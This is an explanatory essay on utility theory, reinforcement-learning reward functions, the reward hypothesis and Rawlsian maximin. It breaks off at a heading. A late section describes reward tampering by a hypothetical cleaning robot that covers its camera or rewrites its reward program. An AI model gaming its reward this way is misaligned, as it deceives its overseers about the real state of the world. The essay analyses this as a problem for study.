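# Reward functions, utility functions and whether a just utility function can be defined

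## What are utility, reward and maximin?

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent what an agent prefers. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe choice under risk. A gamble's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. A reward function also assigns numbers, but it is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number called its reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time.

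Maximin is a rule that ranks options affecting several people by how well the worst-off person does under each. The philosopher John Rawls made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where it gives a workable form to his Difference Principle, the claim that inequalities should benefit the less fortunate. Someone who wants a machine or a public policy to be fair in this sense might hope to write maximin into a utility function or a reward function and then maximise that function. Whether this is possible depends on what utility, reward and maximin mean.

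### Preferences over lotteries

A lottery, or prospect, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A raffle ticket is a lottery in this sense, and so is a medical treatment if someone can put probabilities on its results.

Lotteries matter because a ranking of sure outcomes fixes only the order of the numbers that represent it, which makes averages of those numbers meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two even gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But relabelling the 5 as a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order and gives the second gamble the higher average, 5 against 3.

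The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in 1944 by starting from preferences between lotteries. They showed that if those preferences meet certain conditions, or axioms, then numbers exist whose averages are meaningful. The usual modern list has four axioms. Below, X, Y and Z are any lotteries (a sure outcome counts as a lottery with one entry), and pX + (1 − p)Y is the lottery that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise.

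*Completeness* requires that, for any X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, Y at least as good as X, or both, in which case the agent is indifferent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that a person who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies the axiom, because indifference is still a judgement. A person with no view on how the two compare does not satisfy it. Having no view is hard to imagine with fruit but easier with larger matters. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

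The *transitivity* axiom requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. It is usually defended with a money pump, a series of trades that drains money from someone who breaks the axiom. Suppose a café customer prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. Starting with a cocoa, the customer pays a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for cocoa, and so ends up with the original drink and three pence less. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that a customer who sees the whole sequence coming would take the first swap and refuse the second. It repairs the argument with a different sequence of offers, in which even a customer with perfect foresight pays a penny for something that was available for free.

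*Continuity* requires that if Y lies between X and Z in the agent's ranking, some probability p makes the agent indifferent between having Y for sure and the lottery pX + (1 − p)Z. This means no outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs every ordinary gain. Many people reject this at first because they think they would not accept any risk of death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of death.

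*Independence* means that X is at least as good as Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z is at least as good as pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p above 0 and below 1. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which one the agent prefers. Bowling and colleagues give the example of two coins with the same weighting. Both yield chocolate on tails, but on heads one yields an apple and the other a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer to flip the apple coin, however the coins are weighted, because chocolate is equally likely with either coin.

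Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain money. In the second choice, the 66 tickets pay nothing under both options, which leaves $2,400 on 34 tickets against $2,500 on 33. Many people then choose the $2,500 option. Within each choice, the 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so under independence they should not affect the decision, and without them the two choices are identical. Anyone who switches between the $2,400 and $2,500 options therefore violates the axiom. Decision theorists disagree about whether switching is a mistake.

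### The theorem and what it leaves open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery L with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

For a finite set of outcomes, the utility of the worst can be set at 0 and that of the best at 1. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam,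 then Bangkok has utility 3/4.

Independence lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble without making the lottery better or worse. Once we have replaced them all and combined the probabilities in the normal way, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the overall chance of the best one is the expected utility of the original lottery. A higher chance of the best outcome is better, so the better of two lotteries is the one with the higher expected utility.

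The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, and every preference between lotteries would stay the same. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. This property is called uniqueness up to positive affine transformation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares it to temperature, which can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit even though the two scales have different zeros and units. So it makes no sense to say that one outcome has "twice the utility" of another, but it does make sense to say that the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. The theorem also doesn't link one person's scale to another's.

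The theorem also doesn't establish what anyone ought to want. Its axioms constrain only how an agent's preferences relate to one another, so a miser and a philanthropist can both satisfy them, each with their own utility function. This is one reason to distinguish expected utility theory from utilitarianism, the moral view that we should maximise the total well-being of everyone.

Utility also differs from money. Suppose someone assigns utility 0 to £0, 1 to £100 and 4 to £1,000. A 20% chance of £1,000 is worth £200 on average, but its expected utility is 0.8, so this person would rather have £100 for sure. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses these numbers to show how economists model aversion to financial risk, with each extra pound adding less utility than the one before. The utilities already account for the risk aversion, so the agent still maximises expected utility.

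Theorists disagree about what utility is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some take it to measure something real, such as strength of desire. Others, including many contemporary economists, treat it only as a convenient summary of preferences. The theorem holds on both readings, but the difference matters when someone wants to add up several people's utilities or find the lowest.

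### Reward, return and policy

Reinforcement learning researchers usually model an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, is a standard introduction. At each step, the agent observes the environment's current state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, given that the agent took action a in state s.

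These probabilities have the Markov property, meaning they depend only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. Sutton and Barto regard it as a restriction on how we describe states, requiring each state to include whatever in the past makes a difference to the future.

Their running example is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. In either state the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also return to its base to recharge. Each can brings a reward of 1. Searching finds more cans than waiting, but searching on a low battery may drain it completely. If that happens, someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

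A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Formally, it assigns a probability to each action in each state, so the choice may involve chance. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy for the robot. Another is to choose between waiting and recharging by coin toss whenever the battery is low.

The agent's aim is to collect reward over the whole run, so a policy that gets many cans now may still be a bad one if it ends in a rescue. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

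G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the first reward, R₂ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot picks up two cans in the first step and one in the second, and runs flat in the third. Without discounting (γ = 1), the return is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. With γ = 0.9, it is 2 + 0.9 − 2.43 = 0.47, because the rescue comes later and so counts less. With γ = 0, only the next reward would count.

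Discounting can also keep the sum of rewards finite when a process runs forever. A game of chess ends, so its rewards have a finite sum even without discounting. But if a process earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, the undiscounted sum is infinite. With γ below 1, the sum is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

The return can vary from run to run because both the environment and the policy can involve chance, so the agent maximises the expected return. Designers, rather than the agent, set the rewards, and Sutton and Barto warn that designers should reward what they actually want. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

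A history, which some researchers call a trajectory, is the whole sequence of observations (or states) and actions in one run. Bowling and colleagues use the fact that a policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history of a given length. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a lottery whose outcomes are histories. A utility function can grade a history as a whole and weigh any of its features in any way. Rewards instead arrive one at a time, and a *Markov reward* depends only on the latest step, so earlier events can affect it only through the current state.

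### Rules for comparing groups

Utility and reward, as defined so far, apply to a single agent. When an option affects several people, we have a list of utilities, u₁, …, uₙ, one for each person, and need a way to compare lists. A social welfare function turns each list into one number for the group.

The utilitarian rule adds up the utilities, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. Maximin takes the smallest, min(u₁, …, uₙ). The two rules can disagree. If three people have utilities (3, 3, 3) in one outcome and (2, 9, 9) in another, the sums are 9 and 20, so the utilitarian rule favours the second outcome. The minimums are 3 and 2, so maximin favours the first.

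Maximin considers only the worst-off, so it treats (2, 2, 2) and (2, 9, 9) as equally good. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen proposed a refinement called *leximin* that breaks such ties (Mongin and Pivato, 2021, *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*). If the worst-off people in two outcomes are equally well off, we set aside one worst-off person from each outcome and compare the worst-off among those who remain, continuing until we find a difference or run out of people. Leximin therefore ranks (2, 9, 9) above (2, 2, 2).

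Strictly speaking, leximin is a ranking, not a social welfare function, because it never produces a number. Gustafsson (2018) notes in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* that real numbers cannot represent such an ordering, which is true when utilities can vary continuously. For a short list of outcomes, one could number the places in the ranking, but nothing would justify averaging those numbers.

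The word "maximin" also has an older use in decision theory, for a rule about how one person should choose under uncertainty. Under this rule, the person judges each prospect by its worst possible outcome, however unlikely, and chooses the prospect whose worst outcome is best. Gustafsson keeps this rule separate from maximin between people. The distinction matters because someone can care above all about the worst-off member of society without being a pessimist about every gamble.

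### Before or after the dice fall

Maximin as stated compares outcomes that are certain. When outcomes are uncertain, we have to take the minimum over people and also average over possible outcomes, and the result depends on which we do first.

*Ex ante maximin* averages first. It works out each person's expected utility and then takes the lowest. *Ex post maximin* finds the lowest utility in each possible outcome and then averages those minimums. If outcome s has probability pₛ and gives person i the utility uᵢ(s), the two values are

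ex ante: minᵢ Σₛ pₛuᵢ(s)

ex post: Σₛ pₛ minᵢ uᵢ(s).

Mongin and Pivato give an example in which the two rank policies in opposite ways. It involves two people, and the numbers are amounts of money gained or lost from a common starting point. The first person has a 3/10 chance of bad luck, such as an illness. If society does nothing, this person gets −1 with bad luck and 4 without it, while the second person gets 2.5 either way. An insurance policy changes the first person's amounts to 1 and 3 and the second person's to 2.

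| | Exposed person's average | Other person's average | Ex ante maximin | Ex post maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.45 |
| Insurance | 2.4 | 2 | 2 | 1.7 |

Ex ante maximin favours doing nothing, because both people then have an average of 2.5. Ex post maximin favours insurance. Without insurance, the lowest amount is −1 in the bad case and 2.5 in the good case, which averages to 1.45. With insurance, the lowest amounts are 1 and 2, which average to 1.7.

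The ex post value cannot exceed the ex ante value. In each outcome, the minimum is at most what any particular person gets, so the average of the minimums is at most every person's average, including the lowest. The two values are equal when the same person is worst off in every outcome or when there is only one possible outcome.

### Two people and a coin

An even simpler case shows how all these rules differ. Suppose a foundation has money for one full scholarship and two candidates, Ida and Tom. Option A gives the scholarship to Ida, so she has utility 10 and Tom has 0. Option B gives it to Tom, with the utilities reversed. Option C splits the money into two small grants, and each candidate has utility 4. Under option M, the foundation tosses a fair coin and carries out A on heads and B on tails. Gustafsson discusses a case with the same structure, in which a coin toss gives one person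 5 and the other 1, and the alternative gives both 2 for certain.

| Option | Ida, Tom | Utilitarian sum | Ex ante maximin | Ex post maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| M | (10, 0) or (0, 10), evenly | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Options A, B and C involve no chance, so their ex ante and ex post values are the same. The two values differ for M. Before the toss, Ida and Tom each have an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so the ex ante minimum is 5. After the toss, one of them has 0 whichever way the coin lands, so the ex post value, which is the average of the minimums, is 0. The utilitarian sum needs only one column because adding and averaging can be done in either order. Adding the two expected utilities of 5 gives 10, and so does averaging two outcomes that each add up to 10.

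The sum therefore ranks A, B and M equally and puts C last. Ex ante maximin puts M first, then C, then A and B tied. Ex post maximin puts C first and ranks the other three equally.

All three rankings assume that Ida's and Tom's numbers are on the same scale, so that a 4 for Ida is as good as a 4 for Tom. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't guarantee this. We will keep the assumption until we discuss how to compare different people's utilities.

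## When do a reward function and a utility function say the same thing?

Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. Sutton claimed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives, called the reward.

A utility function over histories already puts everything that matters on one scale and averages over chance. The hypothesis adds that the value can be split into one number per step, and that adding up those numbers is enough. The computer scientist John McCarthy described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues explain that if McCarthy and Sutton are both right, someone who could build an agent that maximises any reward would have solved the problem of building an intelligent machine.

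Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is just one prescribed action in each state, the hypothesis is trivially true, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. We can give a reward of 1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other, which makes the prescribed policy the best one. But this reward ranks the other policies only by how often and how early they depart from the prescribed one, and a designer may think some departures are much worse than others.

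Bowling and colleagues therefore require the reward function to rank all policies in the same order as the goal does. They define a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, its lottery over histories of each length is at least as good as the other's. The reward hypothesis then means that every such goal has a reward function and a way of discounting that together give this ranking.

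### A reward that remembers everything

One version of the hypothesis follows immediately from the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. If preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy the four axioms, they have a utility function u. We can then define the reward for a step t, taken after a history h, as the change in utility that the step brings about:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

When we add up these rewards over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the full history minus the utility of the empty history. The utility of the empty history is a constant, so the expected sum of rewards ranks policies exactly as expected utility does.

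For example, suppose a designer wants a catering robot to serve fish at one meal and pasta at the other, in either order. A day with both dishes has utility 1, and everything else has utility 0. Serving fish at lunch leaves the utility at 0, so its reward is 0. Serving pasta at dinner then earns 1, but it would earn 0 if lunch had also been pasta.

The reward for dinner depends on what happened at lunch, and this kind of reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues note that computing it may require a complete memory of the past, which no bounded agent or observer has. It is also hard to learn from. With only two actions available at each step, there are more than a billion sequences of 30 actions, so an agent would almost never see the same history twice. The harder question is when a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, is enough.

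### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues answer this question by adding a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, to the four from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Write t·h for the history that begins with the step t and continues with h. Their Markov Reward Theorem establishes that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u, a Markov reward r and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each possible step, such that expected utility represents the preferences, the empty history has utility 0, and

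u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. For a history of three steps, the formula gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). The utility is the ordinary discounted return if γ(t) is the same for every step, and the plain sum of rewards if γ(t) is always 1.

The fifth axiom concerns what happens when the same step comes before two different histories, A and B. It requires the step to multiply the difference between them by γ(t):

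u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Suppose A is a day at the beach, with utility 10, and B is a day at a museum, with utility 4. The step t is an hour on a crowded train, with reward −1 and γ(t) = 0.5. The train followed by the beach has utility −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, and the train followed by the museum has utility −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. Adding the train reduces the difference in utility between the two days from 6 to 3.

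An axiom about preferences cannot mention utilities, because the theorem is supposed to show that utilities exist. Bowling and colleagues therefore state it as indifference between two lotteries. With γ(t) = 0.5, the lotteries are these:

| Lottery | 2/3 chance | 1/3 chance | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | train, then beach (4) | museum, no train (4) | 4 |
| Two | train, then museum (1) | beach, no train (10) | 4 |

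In general, the chances are 1/(1 + γ(t)) and γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)). With γ(t) = 1, both are one half, and the axiom means that the traveller doesn't care which of the two days the train ride comes before. The same γ(t) must work for every pair of histories. The train ride can shrink or remove the differences between days out, but it can't reverse the traveller's preference between any two.

The main step of the proof sets the utility of the empty history to 0, defines r(t) as the utility of the step t on its own, and applies the axiom with A = h and B = the empty history. The equation above then becomes u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the formula in the theorem. The current version of the paper links to a formalisation in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

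The reward function is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. Unlike with a utility function, adding a constant changes the preferences it represents, because adding 1 to every reward raises the value of long histories relative to short ones. Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that constructs r and γ from the designer's preferences between lotteries. It finds the discount by comparing a step taken once with the same step taken twice. If taking it once is worth 2 and taking it twice is worth 3, the repeat adds 1, half as much as the first step, so γ(t) is 0.5.

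The catering robot's goal breaks the fifth axiom. Pasta at dinner is better than fish if lunch was fish, but worse if lunch was pasta. So if γ is positive for one lunch, it would have to be negative for the other, whatever the two dinners are worth on their own.

### How researchers arrived at the fifth axiom

The theorem builds on three earlier papers. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) examines whether a rational agent has to discount the future at a fixed rate. Pitis imagines an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has utility 100, staying on the high path 50, and staying on the middle path 0. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up.

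Pitis also assigns utilities to some routes that combine the paths. These utilities don't look irrational, but no reward function with a state for each path and a fixed discount below 1 can reproduce them all. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that give the best route from each path its correct value also give staying high a value of −30 and staying in the middle a value of −20. Both values are wrong, and so is their order.

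To find out what rationality does require, Pitis added three axioms to the usual four. The most important, *dynamic consistency*, requires that an agent's preferences between plans for what to do after an action stay the same once it has taken the action. The agent's utilities before and after the action therefore represent the same preferences over those plans, so they can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant (see section 1). The constant is the action's reward, and the multiplier is its discount.

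Under this argument, the multiplier can differ between actions and can even be 1 or more, as long as the agent discounts the future in the long run. Pitis also proves that, for any fixed discount below 1, there is an ordinary reward function with the same optimal policy as the agent's true utility function. But that reward function may rank the other policies in the wrong order, which is a drawback because an agent in a complicated environment may never find the optimal policy.

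*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, using only rewards. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories. The paper proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and Bob should take a different action in each state. The catering robot has the same problem. Let f₁ and p₁ be the rewards for fish and pasta at lunch, and f₂ and p₂ the rewards at dinner.

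| Lunch, dinner | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Fish, pasta | Yes | f₁ + γp₂ |
| Pasta, fish | Yes | p₁ + γf₂ |
| Fish, fish | No | f₁ + γf₂ |
| Pasta, pasta | No | p₁ + γp₂ |

The returns of the two acceptable menus add up to f₁ + p₁ + γ(f₂ + p₂), as do those of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable menus had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, their total would be higher too, so no choice of rewards works, whatever the discount. Bowling and colleagues call this an *entailment* counterexample, because making the two acceptable menus optimal entails that the unacceptable ones are optimal too.

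The problem doesn't depend on the details of the environment either. Abel and colleagues use the fact that an agent can improve any policy until it is optimal by changing its choice in one state at a time. So it must be possible to get from any acceptable policy to any other through such single changes, without passing through an unacceptable one. The two mixed menus differ at both meals, so changing one into the other a meal at a time passes through an unacceptable menu, either fish twice or pasta twice.

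Alice can sometimes find a suitable reward function by relaxing her requirements. Suppose she accepts every menu except pasta twice. No reward function can make the three acceptable menus equal without making pasta twice equal to them as well. But if she only needs them all to be better than pasta twice, she can give a reward of 1 for fish and 0 for pasta at each meal.

A different kind of counterexample involves a state that Bob never reaches. Alice wants him to take a particular action there, but no reward can distinguish two policies that lead to identical histories. Bowling and colleagues call this the *steady state* type and exclude it by assuming that policies are equally good if they produce the same histories.

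These cases might seem contrived, so Abel and colleagues also tested random ones. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and used an algorithm to check whether a suitable reward function existed. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function. Reward functions could express a smaller proportion of the sets as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real tasks are not random sets of policies, so we can't infer from this experiment how often designers will run into the problem. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them, so Alice may need to know where Bob will operate.

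Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh added a *memorylessness* axiom to the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. It requires that the ranking of two possible futures never depends on the past that led to the present state. They proved that all five axioms hold exactly when each step has a reward and a positive multiplier that applies to everything after it. This is like the formula in the Markov Reward Theorem, except that the multiplier can be greater than 1.

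For the plain sum of rewards, where every multiplier is 1, they needed a stronger axiom called *additivity*. Memorylessness means that the past cannot change which of two futures is better, and additivity means that it also cannot change how much better. Bowling and colleagues showed that temporal γ-indifference covers both cases, with additivity corresponding to γ(t) = 1 for every step.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe an even stricter condition, in which only the starting and final states matter. They suggest this fits chess and freestyle swimming but not gymnastics or diving, where the judges care how the athlete performs.

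### Putting the past into the state

Whether a reward is Markov depends on how we describe the state. If the catering robot's state at dinner includes what it served at lunch, the designer can reward pasta after fish and fish after pasta. This removes the counterexample but makes the set of states larger. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares several ways of specifying objectives and finds that some can handle a case like the catering robot's where Markov rewards cannot. One is a *reward machine*, a small device that keeps track of certain past events and sets the reward based on them.

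The agent also needs memory when the designer's utility depends on the total but isn't a simple sum. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that should gather a certain amount of a resource and no more. If the target is five cans, the fifth can is good and the sixth is bad, even though the agent collects both with the same action. To tell them apart, the agent needs to know how many cans it already has.

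Vamplew and colleagues use "utility function" for a function that converts returns into a measure of the user's satisfaction. This is not always a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Suppose the user loses one point for each can above or below the target of five, and the robot is equally likely to collect none or ten. The user loses five points in every run, so the expected score is −5. But if we average the returns before scoring them, we get five cans and a score of 0. Only the score of −5 is an expected utility. The order of averaging matters here for the same reason as for maximin.

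### What a reward function stands for

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare goals to language. Linguists distinguish a sentence's form, its syntax, from its meaning, its semantics. For Abel and Ho, rewards are the syntax of a goal, and its semantics is a preference relation over policies. A reward of 7, like a utility of 7, means nothing by itself. The reward acquires meaning only when we specify how rewards combine and how the result ranks policies.

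On this view, a reward function and a utility function are equivalent when they represent the same preferences, even if their numbers differ widely. For example, a runner whose long-term goal is a fast marathon might also reward each day's improvement in training. If there is no penalty for getting slower, the best strategy is to get slower and improve again repeatedly. If the penalty for each minute lost equals the reward for each minute gained, this cycle earns no net reward. The computer scientist Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that adding rewards balanced in this way never changes which policy is optimal.

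The analogy also makes it natural to compare different ways of expressing goals. Abel and Ho list eleven, including average reward, temporal logic and objectives with constraints. Markov rewards are easy to compute with, because an agent can calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. But many alternatives can express goals that Markov rewards cannot. Abel and Ho leave open whether researchers should start with a convenient form and see what it can express, or start with the preferences and look for a form that fits. Someone who wants to write a principle of justice into a reward function has to start with the preferences, and maximin over time is a difficult case.

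Choosing a Markov reward also restricts what a designer can ask for. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) stresses that anyone who writes one down accepts all five axioms, including completeness. Some philosophers think that values such as happiness and justice can be incomparable. Ruth Chang's illustration is that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length. A reward function cannot treat two values as incomparable, because it always produces a number.

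### Signals and the state of the world

So far, utility has been a function of histories, which contain only what the agent observes and does. But people usually care about the world itself. A householder wants a robot to clean the floor, not just to record images of a floor that looks clean. In *Utility versus Reward function*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong therefore defines utility over whole worlds and reward over histories, and asks when the two lead to the same behaviour.

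Each world includes the agent's history, but many worlds can share the same history. Armstrong shows that if the number of steps is fixed in advance, we can convert either function into the other. Going from reward to utility is easy, because we can give each world a utility equal to the sum of the rewards in its history.

We can turn a utility function into a reward function by choosing some policy as a baseline. At each step, the reward is the change in the expected utility of following the baseline from then on. As with r(t; h), the intermediate terms cancel, so an agent that maximises the reward chooses the same policies as one that maximises the utility.

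When a process can continue forever, every bounded reward function with discounting still has a matching bounded utility function, but the reverse is not true. Armstrong imagines an agent that can choose between two actions, a and b, at every step. The utility is 1 if it chooses a forever and 0 if it ever chooses b. If the baseline is "always choose b", expected utility under it is 0 after every history, so the reward is always 0 and gives the agent no reason to choose a.

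Changing the baseline to "always choose a" helps here. The agent then loses utility the first time it chooses b, and the reward function can penalise that choice. With a discount of 0.9, however, the penalty must be larger the later that choice comes, to make up for the discounting. It is 1 at the first step and about 175 at the fiftieth, and it has no upper limit. Armstrong's conversion works when choices in the distant future make almost no difference to utility, but even then the rewards may be unbounded.

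These results also assume that the agent calculates every probability perfectly. Armstrong suggests that, in practice, utility functions are more useful when we know what outcome we want, and reward functions when we know which immediate moves are good.

A more serious difference appears when the agent can interfere with the reward signal, which researchers call *reward tampering*. Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward whenever its camera shows a clean floor. It could clean the floor, or it could tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. Both earn the same reward, but only the first produces the clean floor that the householder wants. The robot might also be able to change the program that calculates the reward, so that the reward is high whatever the camera shows.

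An agent that maximised a utility function over worlds would have no reason to do either. It would predict that taping a photograph over the lens leaves the floor dirty, so it would give that plan a low expected utility. A commenter on Armstrong's post worried that such an agent might do something terrible to reach a better state and then erase its memory of having done it. Armstrong replied that this would only appeal to an agent that maximises its *belief* about how much utility there is. An agent that maximises the utility itself gains nothing from a false belief. Its utility function can also depend on the world's actual history, which erasing a memory doesn't change.

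This is consistent with the equivalence results. In Armstrong's conversion, the history includes the robot's action of covering the lens, so a reward that correctly reflected expected utility would be low from that point on. But real rewards come from sensors, programs and people, which can be wrong about the world. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to base the reward on observations that the agent doesn't have, such as footage of the first camera from a second one. This makes tampering harder, but an agent may be able to fool the second camera too.

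### What the trained agent pursues

The reward function used in training is also different from whatever the trained agent comes to pursue. Training adjusts a policy so that it tends to collect more reward, but it doesn't insert the reward function into the agent as a goal. Suppose the can-collecting robot trains in offices where every can is red and nothing else is. A policy of collecting cans and a policy of collecting red objects would earn the same rewards, so training gives no reason to expect one over the other. The two policies would behave differently if the robot later came across a red stapler.

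Training can also stop well short of the maximum reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* quotes a passage in which Sutton and Barto explain that an agent can always be trying to increase its reward without ever reaching the maximum. Designers also don't always choose rewards purely to describe the task. Abel and colleagues note that some rewards act as "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn faster.

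For these reasons, we cannot infer an agent's preferences from the reward function its designers used. We also cannot easily infer them from its behaviour, because every fixed way of acting maximises some reward function. A designer who wrote a fair reward function would still have to check whether the trained agent acts fairly in situations it never met in training.

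## Does justice require maximin?

A designer who wants a just utility function must first decide which options are more just than others. Maximin is one way to rank them, and it owes much of its appeal to Rawls, though the principle he defended is narrower than "maximise the lowest utility". The economist John Harsanyi also started from an idea of impartial choice but arrived at utilitarianism.

### The original position

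In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) imagines people agreeing on principles to govern their society. They want to advance their own interests and don't envy one another. They choose behind a *veil of ignorance*. They know general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, talents or tastes, so nobody can tailor the principles to suit themselves. Rawls calls this situation the *original position* and holds that the just principles are the ones people would agree to there.

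He argues that they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone an equal right to the widest set of basic liberties that all can have together, including the vote, free speech and freedom of conscience. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and, under what is called the *difference principle*, permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible.

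These demands have a strict order. Pettit (1974), in a review also titled *A Theory of Justice*, explains that the second principle can never justify compromising the first. So a society must not trade political rights for higher incomes, even if the poorest would gain most. Fair opportunity in turn comes before the difference principle.

The difference principle also doesn't mention utility. Rawls measures how people fare by their share of *primary goods*, things anyone would want whatever their plans, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. In the simplest version, the least advantaged are the people with the lowest income and wealth. Gibson, in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, therefore describes maximin applied to happiness as only loosely Rawlsian.

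The principle also applies only to the *basic structure*, meaning a society's main political and economic institutions, and it compares the long-term prospects of people in different social positions. Rawls explicitly excludes the case of someone dividing goods among needy people they know. The foundation's choice between Ida and Tom in section 1 is outside the principle's scope too.

Because the principle compares positions, it doesn't matter who occupies them. Rawls (2001) illustrates this in *Justice as Fairness* with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which India in 1800 could have one of three constitutions. The numbers are shares of primary goods.

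| Constitution | Indians | British | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 115 | 140 | 115 |

The difference principle favours constitution 3. The Indians could object that they would have 120 under constitution 2. Rawls replies that the principle doesn't appeal to the self-interest of any named group. Whoever is worst off under constitution 3 has more than whoever is worst off under constitution 2.

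### When to expect the worst

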